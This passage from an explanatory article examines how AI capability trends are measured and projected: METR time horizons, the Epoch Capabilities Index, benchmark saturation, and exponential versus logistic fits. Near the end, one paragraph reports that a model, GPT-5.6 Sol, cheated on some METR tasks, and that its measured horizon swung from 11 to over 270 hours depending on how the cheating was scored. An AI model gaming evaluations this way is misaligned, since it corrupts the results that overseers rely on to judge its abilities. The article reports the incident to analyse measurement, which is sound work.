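The same results can look exponential, linear or S-shaped, depending on what the vertical axis shows. Suppose the best model's horizon is one hour in month 0 and doubles every seven months.

| Month | Time horizon | Doublings since month 0 | Chance of success at a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 | 33% |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
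| 21 | 8 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 35 | 32 hours | 5 | 89% |

The last column follows from METR's regression if each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. The horizon grows exponentially, so the number of doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours) grows linearly. The chance of success rises by 13 percentage points, then 17, 17, 13 and 9, so its growth speeds up and then slows down.

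All three columns rank the models in the same order, and anyone who has one column can calculate the other two. A journalist could use correct numbers to report explosive growth, steady growth or a recent slowdown, depending on the column. More data of the same kind would not settle which column describes "capability", because any new result could be expressed in all three.

### Percentage scores

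The percentage of questions a model gets right is on a ratio scale, so 40% is twice as many correct answers as 20%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* shows how soon the 100% limit rules out exponential growth. It examines four charts in which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponential curves to benchmark scores. His curve for GDPval, which measures how often a model's work is at least as good as a human expert's, was at 87% on 5 March 2026 and had a doubling time of 237 days. It would therefore pass 100% in late April and reach 174% by the end of October.

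The post is right that such charts don't support a claim of exponential improvement, but wrong to treat them as evidence that improvement in AI is slowing. In the table above, the chance of success rises more and more slowly after month 21, even though the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. A benchmark made of 16-hour tasks would show the same slowdown 14 months later. Any benchmark that models eventually master will show a slowdown, and its timing depends on how hard the benchmark is.

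Multiple-choice scores also have a floor, since a model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25%. If a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. When the share it can solve doubles from 20% to 40%, its score rises by only three eighths, from 40% to 55%.

The highest achievable score can be well below 100%, because some benchmark questions are faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 then addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.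 Some were presumably minor, so the true ceiling was higher, but nobody could have known from the old scores whether a model that levelled off at 65% had stopped improving or had reached that ceiling.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can expect. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, because a new kind of model might pull ahead again.

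Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce:

S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index S runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92% on a benchmark of 400 questions. Ordinary statistics gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the gap, and S is 0.05, which counts as low. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, in place of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. The standard error becomes 7.8 points and S becomes 0.86, which counts as high.

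Using the full number of questions instead left the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the estimate that nearly half are saturated. The index also treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even when all the top models are stuck at 30%.

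### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over when easier ones stop separating models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left-hand side is the expected score of model m on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

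The slope α_b determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI infers capability, difficulty and slope by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlaps between the benchmarks that models have taken make up for the missing scores. For example, a model that has taken only an easy benchmark can be compared with one that has taken only a hard benchmark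 if a third model has taken both.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, each difference C_m − D_b stays the same, and so does each predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

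Ratios between ECI scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the current scale. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, it was 35% or 46% higher, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparisons between differences in scores still hold when the scale changes. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4, which is true whatever zero and unit the scale uses.

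Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. This equality comes from the choice of formula. Let us define a new capability K_m = e^(C_m) and a new difficulty L_b = e^(D_b). The formula then becomes:

score(m, b) = K_m^α_b / (K_m^α_b + L_b^α_b)

The two versions make identical predictions, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. Yet capability that rises linearly when measured as C grows exponentially when measured as K. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, which would give K a doubling time of about 15 months. But they could have chosen a unit of any size. With units half as large, capability would rise by 1.1 a year and K would double in seven and a half months. A linear rise in capability can therefore be presented as exponential growth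 with any doubling time.

Ho and colleagues also linked their scale to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models for which they had both measures and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, which means it doubles about every four months. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the exponential curve on METR's therefore largely show the same progress on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the current index, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five points on it.

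A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse on a test that uses images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four. By that analysis, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence". Measured progress on a single scale therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the scale includes.

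### Equal doublings, unequal difficulty

A time horizon measures task length on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. But it isn't necessarily twice as hard, and going from four hours to eight isn't necessarily as big an advance for an AI as going from four minutes to eight.

METR's regression assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks with the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in one place and flat in another:

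log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂(t))

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each model has its own ability, α, while β is the same for all models. The spline f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It can rise or stay flat as tasks get longer, but it can't fall. In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each task its own difficulty, inferred from which models succeeded at it, so f became the average difficulty of tasks of a given length.

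The spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means METR's 30-minute tasks are, on average, barely harder for an AI than its two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at tasks of every length, even though the second horizon is nearly two doublings longer.

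To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every family. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and much of the overall gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curve.

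The flat stretch therefore mainly affects comparisons between progress a few years ago and progress now. Recent doublings, from one hour to two and from two to four, took place where the spline is roughly straight, so they are more comparable with each other than with the doublings below 30 minutes. It is hard to know whether the flat stretch is a feature of software work or of the tasks METR chose. Nguyen and Fithian note that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the current range, in which case a doubling from one week to two could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

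They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they found that METR's estimates track something besides task length, namely each model's ability α from the fuller version. When they rescaled α to fit METR's chart, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. On a logarithmic axis, METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability as they define it, and that ability has risen in a roughly straight line.

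### Whether capability has a scale at all

Some critics go further and argue that there is no good measure of AI capability to plot on the vertical axis. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, from the score to the skill tested and from that skill to general capability. A rough correlation at each step is usually enough to show that one system is more capable than another, but showing that it is twice as capable requires exact proportionality at both steps. For example, someone who types twice as fast as a colleague is probably the more experienced office worker, but we wouldn't conclude that they are twice as good at the job.

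Treating hours as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the horizon from about five hours to about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. The confidence intervals are wide, but better measurements wouldn't remove the problem, because on that assumption every doubling adds as much capability as all the progress before it.

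As an explanation, the critics suggest that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If each step up in difficulty multiplies that time by the same factor, an AI whose ability rises by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Outside its flat stretch, Nguyen and Fithian's spline is consistent with this, because difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers is also consistent with it. The maintainers were up to 18 times as fast on the same issues, but few people would call them 18 times as capable.

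This is a good argument against "twice as capable". It is weaker against claims that progress has changed pace. Let x be any measure of progress and g(x) the same measure on a relabelled axis, where g is a smooth, rising function. By the chain rule, the slope on the new axis is:

dg/dt = g′(x) · dx/dt

If dx/dt suddenly doubles, g′(x) is the same just before and after the change, so the slope on the new axis also doubles. In the earlier table, if the horizon began to double twice as fast at month 14, all three columns would immediately rise twice as fast. Changing the axis can remove a gradual bend, but not a sharp one, unless the axis itself has a kink at the same point. A test can have such a kink where one set of tasks is replaced by another that separates models more sharply. Critics have raised this as a possible explanation for the acceleration that Epoch AI found in several measures.

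The other reply is that many questions aren't about general capability. A manager who wants to hand over jobs that take an engineer four hours needs to know how often a model succeeds at four-hour jobs. For that purpose human time is the right unit, and "the horizon has doubled from four hours to eight" means that models now succeed 50% of the time at eight-hour jobs, where before they did so at four-hour jobs. This claim doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, but it also doesn't imply that the model is twice as useful to the manager, who may have few jobs that take between four and eight hours.

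### "5000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend METR's trend for the 80% time horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months, and conclude that by 2030 AI will be roughly "5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They treat a multiple of time horizon as the same multiple of capability, which is the substitution the critics object to.

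O'Neill and colleagues get the arithmetic right but mislabel what is growing. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take 86 months, or from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030. METR measures the length of tasks, but the chart's caption calls this "task difficulty", its title calls it "capabilities", and the text refers to AI systems becoming more "capable". Length is not proportional to difficulty, as the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows, and neither difficulty nor capability has a known zero point, which a 5,000-fold increase would require.

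The forecast is much easier to understand in hours than as "5000 times more capable". GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 minutes, judging by its 50% horizons on METR's two task sets. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives between 50 and 110 hours. The forecast is therefore that by 2030 AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person one to three working weeks, which would matter a great deal.

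O'Neill and colleagues predict that AI in 2030 will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. They also cite a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, which would make GPT-5 only about twice as capable. Because the scale ends at 100%, no system could be more than 3.7 times as capable as GPT-4 by this measure. Measured in doublings of the horizon, the predicted advance from GPT-5 to 2030 is 1.6 times the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

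They do caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But even if it applied to all tasks, completing a task 5,000 times as long would not show that a model is 5,000 times as capable. As a forecast of task length, the claim may well be too low. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for recent frontier models, it will reach one to three working weeks at 80% success well before 2030.

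## Testing the exponential against other curves

Any forecast that extends METR's trend assumes that the time horizon will keep growing exponentially. Other curves fit much of the same data, and some lead to very different forecasts. Researchers have compared the exponential with straight lines, faster-growing curves and curves that level off. The most convincing comparisons test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it.

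### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. METR's original exponential trend has an R² of 0.98, but a high R² doesn't prove that a trend is exponential. The quadratic series 100, 144, 196, 256, 324, 400 from the earlier table of growth types contains no noise, yet an exponential fitted to it has an R² of 0.99. Five periods after the last number, the fitted exponential reaches about 1,680 and the quadratic series only 900.

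A better test hides the latest data. One fits each curve to the early part of the series, uses it to predict the later part, and measures the error. The usual measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √((1/n) · Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²)

Here yᵢ is an actual value, ŷᵢ is the curve's prediction for it, and n is the number of predictions. Suppose a time horizon doubles about every six months, with some noise. We express each measurement as the number of doublings since month 0, fit a straight line and a cubic curve to the first four, and use each curve to predict the last two.

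| Month | Measured doublings | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 2.95 | 3.0 |
| 24 (predicted) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 30 (predicted) | 4.9 | 4.85 | 13.5 |

The cubic curve fits the first four measurements perfectly, but its RMSE on the last two is 6.3 doublings, compared with 0.15 for the line. The cubic has four parameters and the line has two, so the cubic can pass through any four points, but it fits the noise in them along with the trend. Extra parameters never worsen the fit to past data. A straight line is a cubic with two parameters set to zero, so the best cubic fits at least as closely as the best line.

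Cross-validation repeats this test with different parts of the data held out, and what it can show depends on which parts those are. Nguyen and Fithian held out families of tasks, so they tested predictions about new tasks, not about future models. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changes when human times are uncertain, but this doesn't test the shape of the trend, because a single doubling time already assumes an exponential.

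### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two measures were the ECI and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined results from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems on which models get five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI built the third and fourth measures with a formula much like the ECI's.

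In the table below, y is the capability measure and t is the number of years since the first observation. The last column shows what each curve means for METR's time horizon.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two doubling times, with a possible jump |
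| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | One doubling time, or two in succession |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by equal amounts |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Doubling time shortens, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Doublings per year rise by a constant percentage |
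| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted everything later, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated. The initial cutoff ranged from January 2024 for METR's horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured the error over several periods but chose in advance to use the six months after each window as its main test, so it could not pick whichever period made one curve's win look most striking.

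Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress, the other two turned the record into a daily series, one of them by drawing a straight line between successive records. To check the ranking of the curves, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

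The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split predicted them best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. For METR's horizons, that would shorten a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact rate or shape.

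The ECI and the mathematics index don't use human completion times, so their acceleration cannot come from errors in METR's estimates of how long its long tasks take humans. METR (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its data.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, though it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reached a similar result using four language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. The horizons of ten record-setting models fitted one exponential with a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) and no visible bend. But only three of the ten came out before the first reasoning model, so a bend would have been hard to see. The language models' estimates were also much longer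 than the author's for three of the tasks. Adjusting for that lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months.

Epoch AI's winning curve also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, so a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn a separate line for such models. Epoch AI included the split after the change had happened, and cross-validation doesn't remove that advantage. None of its eight curves is logistic. Six can only stay straight or bend upward, and the other two could show a slowdown only as a flatter line, not as an approach to a ceiling. Epoch AI also points out that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

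### What "exponential" means when the measure is a logarithm

Epoch AI's "exponential" curve is not METR's exponential trend. Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, so METR's trend is the one in the table called "global linear". An exponential curve fitted to the logarithm gives:

ln h = a + b · e^(ct), so h = e^a · e^(b · e^(ct))

In double-exponential growth, the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially. Suppose two time horizons start at one hour and both double in the first year. The first grows exponentially, reaching two hours after one year, four after two and eight after three. The second grows double-exponentially, with one doubling in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so it reaches two hours, then eight, then 128. A reader who sees that an "exponential" curve fits Epoch AI's data well could easily take this as support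 for METR's steady trend, when it is evidence for double-exponential growth, which is much faster.

### Exponential or faster

METR reports that its exponential fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. The exponential also fitted best in a June 2026 study of models working without a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Its R² was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a hyperbolic curve and 0.46 for a straight line. The straight line is easy to reject because it leaves more than half the variation unexplained. But the difference between 0.87 and 0.82 is too small to rule out hyperbolic growth, since an exponential can fit even a quadratic series with an R² of 0.99.

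*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point with METR's version 1.1 results. It fits four trends to the models' underlying ability: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months and a horizon of 125 years of human work by mid-2032, while the quadratic curve reaches that horizon in late 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of even one month. In a further version with a finite-time singularity, the estimated date of the singularity stays where the author's initial assumptions put it, so the data contain almost no information about that date.

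A METR author replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The analyst then added the older models, and the four trends still fitted about equally well. These scores come from leaving out one result at a time, which mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps between known points. Epoch AI instead tested how well curves predicted later models, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

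*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a super-exponential curve that can already be tested. It put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. In a discussion started by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, one reader argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against that curve. The reader was right that the curve would miss its date. GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes in December 2025 (interval 32 to 132 minutes), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives figures from METR's data file. But an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours in April 2026. When growth is this fast, a forecast that is too high by a factor of nearly four can be only months early.

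### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling K and initial value x₀ has the formula:

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) · e^(−rt))

A logistic curve with current value x and ceiling K has a proportional growth rate of r(1 − x/K). While x is a tiny share of K, this rate is almost constant at r, so the curve looks exponential. As x approaches K, the rate falls towards zero. The curve gains the most per unit of time at its inflection point, x = K/2, and the gains shrink after that.

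Suppose a quantity starts at 1 with a doubling time of 1. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that begin at the same pace.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

At time 5, the two logistic curves differ by only 3%, although one has a ceiling 100 times as high. By time 10, the curve with the lower ceiling has passed its inflection point, while the other is still within about 1% of the exponential. By time 15, the difference is obvious, but the lower curve has already levelled off.

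A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling falls short of the matching exponential by a percentage about equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling, its inflection point, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models, so a single model's horizon could not clearly show a slowdown even at the inflection point. Several models in a row could, but only after growth had slowed noticeably.

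Small measurement errors can also change the estimated ceiling a lot. In the example, suppose the true curve is exponential and we know the starting value and initial growth rate exactly. If our measurement at time 5 is 1% too low, the fitted logistic curve has a ceiling of about 3,100. If the measurement is 10% too low, the ceiling is about 280. If it is even slightly too high, no ceiling fits. In real data we would also have to estimate the starting value and growth rate, which makes the ceiling even less certain.

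### A logistic curve for METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had argued that a logistic curve would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that recent progress was roughly linear and that a plateau might come soon.

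The inflection comes at half the ceiling, so we can estimate the ceiling by doubling their curve's value at the inflection. According to tdo, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The fitted curve stays close to such values, so it was probably at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

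Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the apparent exponential. In their more detailed model, the horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ determine how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would do so on 6 June 2026. On this view, progress looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when an old one levels off, and it stops if there are no new breakthroughs. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

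They also prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. On a logarithmic scale, this simplified product always bends downward because the growth rate of each factor only falls, while METR's trend bends upward. The fitted model can also bend upward because its second factor stays near 1 until reasoning takes off. The theorem therefore supports the idea of an eventual plateau better than it explains the recent data.

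The single logistic curve fits more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse if both curves minimise the same error.

The two analyses also minimised different errors, which further favours the logistic curve. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the newest models almost entirely determine the result. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A curve that predicted zero for GPT-4 would add only about 2 to the mean squared error across 15 models, but on a logarithmic scale the error would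 be infinite.

Another of Ge and colleagues' results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried their two-part model with exponential curves instead of logistic ones. METR's exponential is a special case of this version, with the reasoning part set to zero, so this version should fit at least as well as METR's. Its error was more than eight times as large because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that comparing these errors is unfair, that their model has more parameters and that they tested it only on data used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is also plausible. The title of the conference version, *Position*, is less cautious and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

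METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is stronger. Without a slowdown, the data reveal almost nothing about the ceiling, and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits just as well as an exponential. METR's description of the logistic curve as a "poor fit" therefore isn't quite right.

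### The forecast against later results

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to test the implied ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, before Ge and colleagues published in February 2026. Its horizon on the same set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 45% above the ceiling, although the interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, includes the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' list of models ends five days before Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

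Later models make the ceiling much harder to defend. Metavert gives these horizons for METR's version 1.1 tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours |
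| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

The change of tasks accounts for some of this growth, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same 55% would bring it to only about 5 hours 10 minutes, well below even the low end of Claude Mythos Preview's interval.

METR's long-run exponential also predicted too low a horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours on the new tasks. If that doubled every 196 days, it would reach about eight hours in April 2026, less than half of Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon. METR considers measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and this one is higher, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the forecast was too low, as Epoch AI's finding of acceleration would suggest, whereas a plateau would have made it too high.

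These results don't test the two-part model, because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's until July 2026. The first real evidence on that forecast is Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, in which the exponential trend continued on new and longer tasks. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026. But July to November is only a little more than one doubling at the recent rate, so a slower levelling-off could look much the same so far.

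Cheating can make such tests impossible to interpret. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest figure is below Claude Mythos Preview's horizon and would suggest that growth had stalled, while the highest would mean about four doublings in two or three months. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the result of adding any of them to a chart would depend mostly on how cheating was scored.

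### "All exponentials end"

People who doubt AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees but argues that we can't tell from this when a trend will level off. UN forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly did the same for solar power growth, but both trends continued well past the predicted turning points. Alexander's leading example of this mistake is Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, which the next AI model soon exceeded.

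In all three examples, someone predicted the end of a trend too early, so the examples can't show how often such predictions are wrong. Alexander's account of the airspeed record includes a trend that did stop. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each raised the record until they reached their limits. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop something better. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted speeds that no aircraft reached. Ge and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which each new technology prolongs growth until no new one arrives. Their general argument could be right even though the date they gave was wrong.

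For trends that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, one version of the rule gives the chance that it lasts at least another s years as:

P = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so T is seven and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He argues that anyone who expects it to end sooner should either explain why this default is wrong or provide a model of what drives progress.

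The result depends heavily on the date from which T is counted. Alexander says to count from the trend's last change, which Epoch AI's study suggests came with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Counting from then, T was about 1.7 years in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years was about 55%. That change could as easily be a further acceleration as a slowdown.

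Alexander would rather forecast from an understanding of the process than from Lindy's law. In an epidemic, forecasters can estimate how many people are susceptible, and therefore the maximum number of infections, long before the curve bends. No one has a comparable estimate of the longest software task an AI could complete.

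## Projecting the trend to a future date

Without such an estimate, a forecaster can still assume that the exponential will continue and calculate when the time horizon will reach a given length. The calculation takes one line, but the likely error is harder to estimate. The best guide to it is the accuracy of similar past forecasts.

### From a starting value to a date

A projection needs a starting value h₀, a doubling time T and a threshold H, which is the task length the forecaster cares about. After a wait of w, the horizon is h₀ · 2^(w/T). Setting this equal to H and solving for w gives:

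wait = T · log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting value and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The threshold is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon must double 3.8 times. The table shows the wait for this and two other thresholds at three doubling times: METR's long-run figure of seven months, its figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023, and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

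| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait at 7 months | Wait at 4.3 months | Wait at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 12 months (February 2027) | 7 months (September 2026) | 6 months (August 2026) |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 months (April 2028) | 16 months (June 2027) | 14 months (March 2027) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months (May 2030) | 32 months (September 2028) | 27 months (April 2028) |

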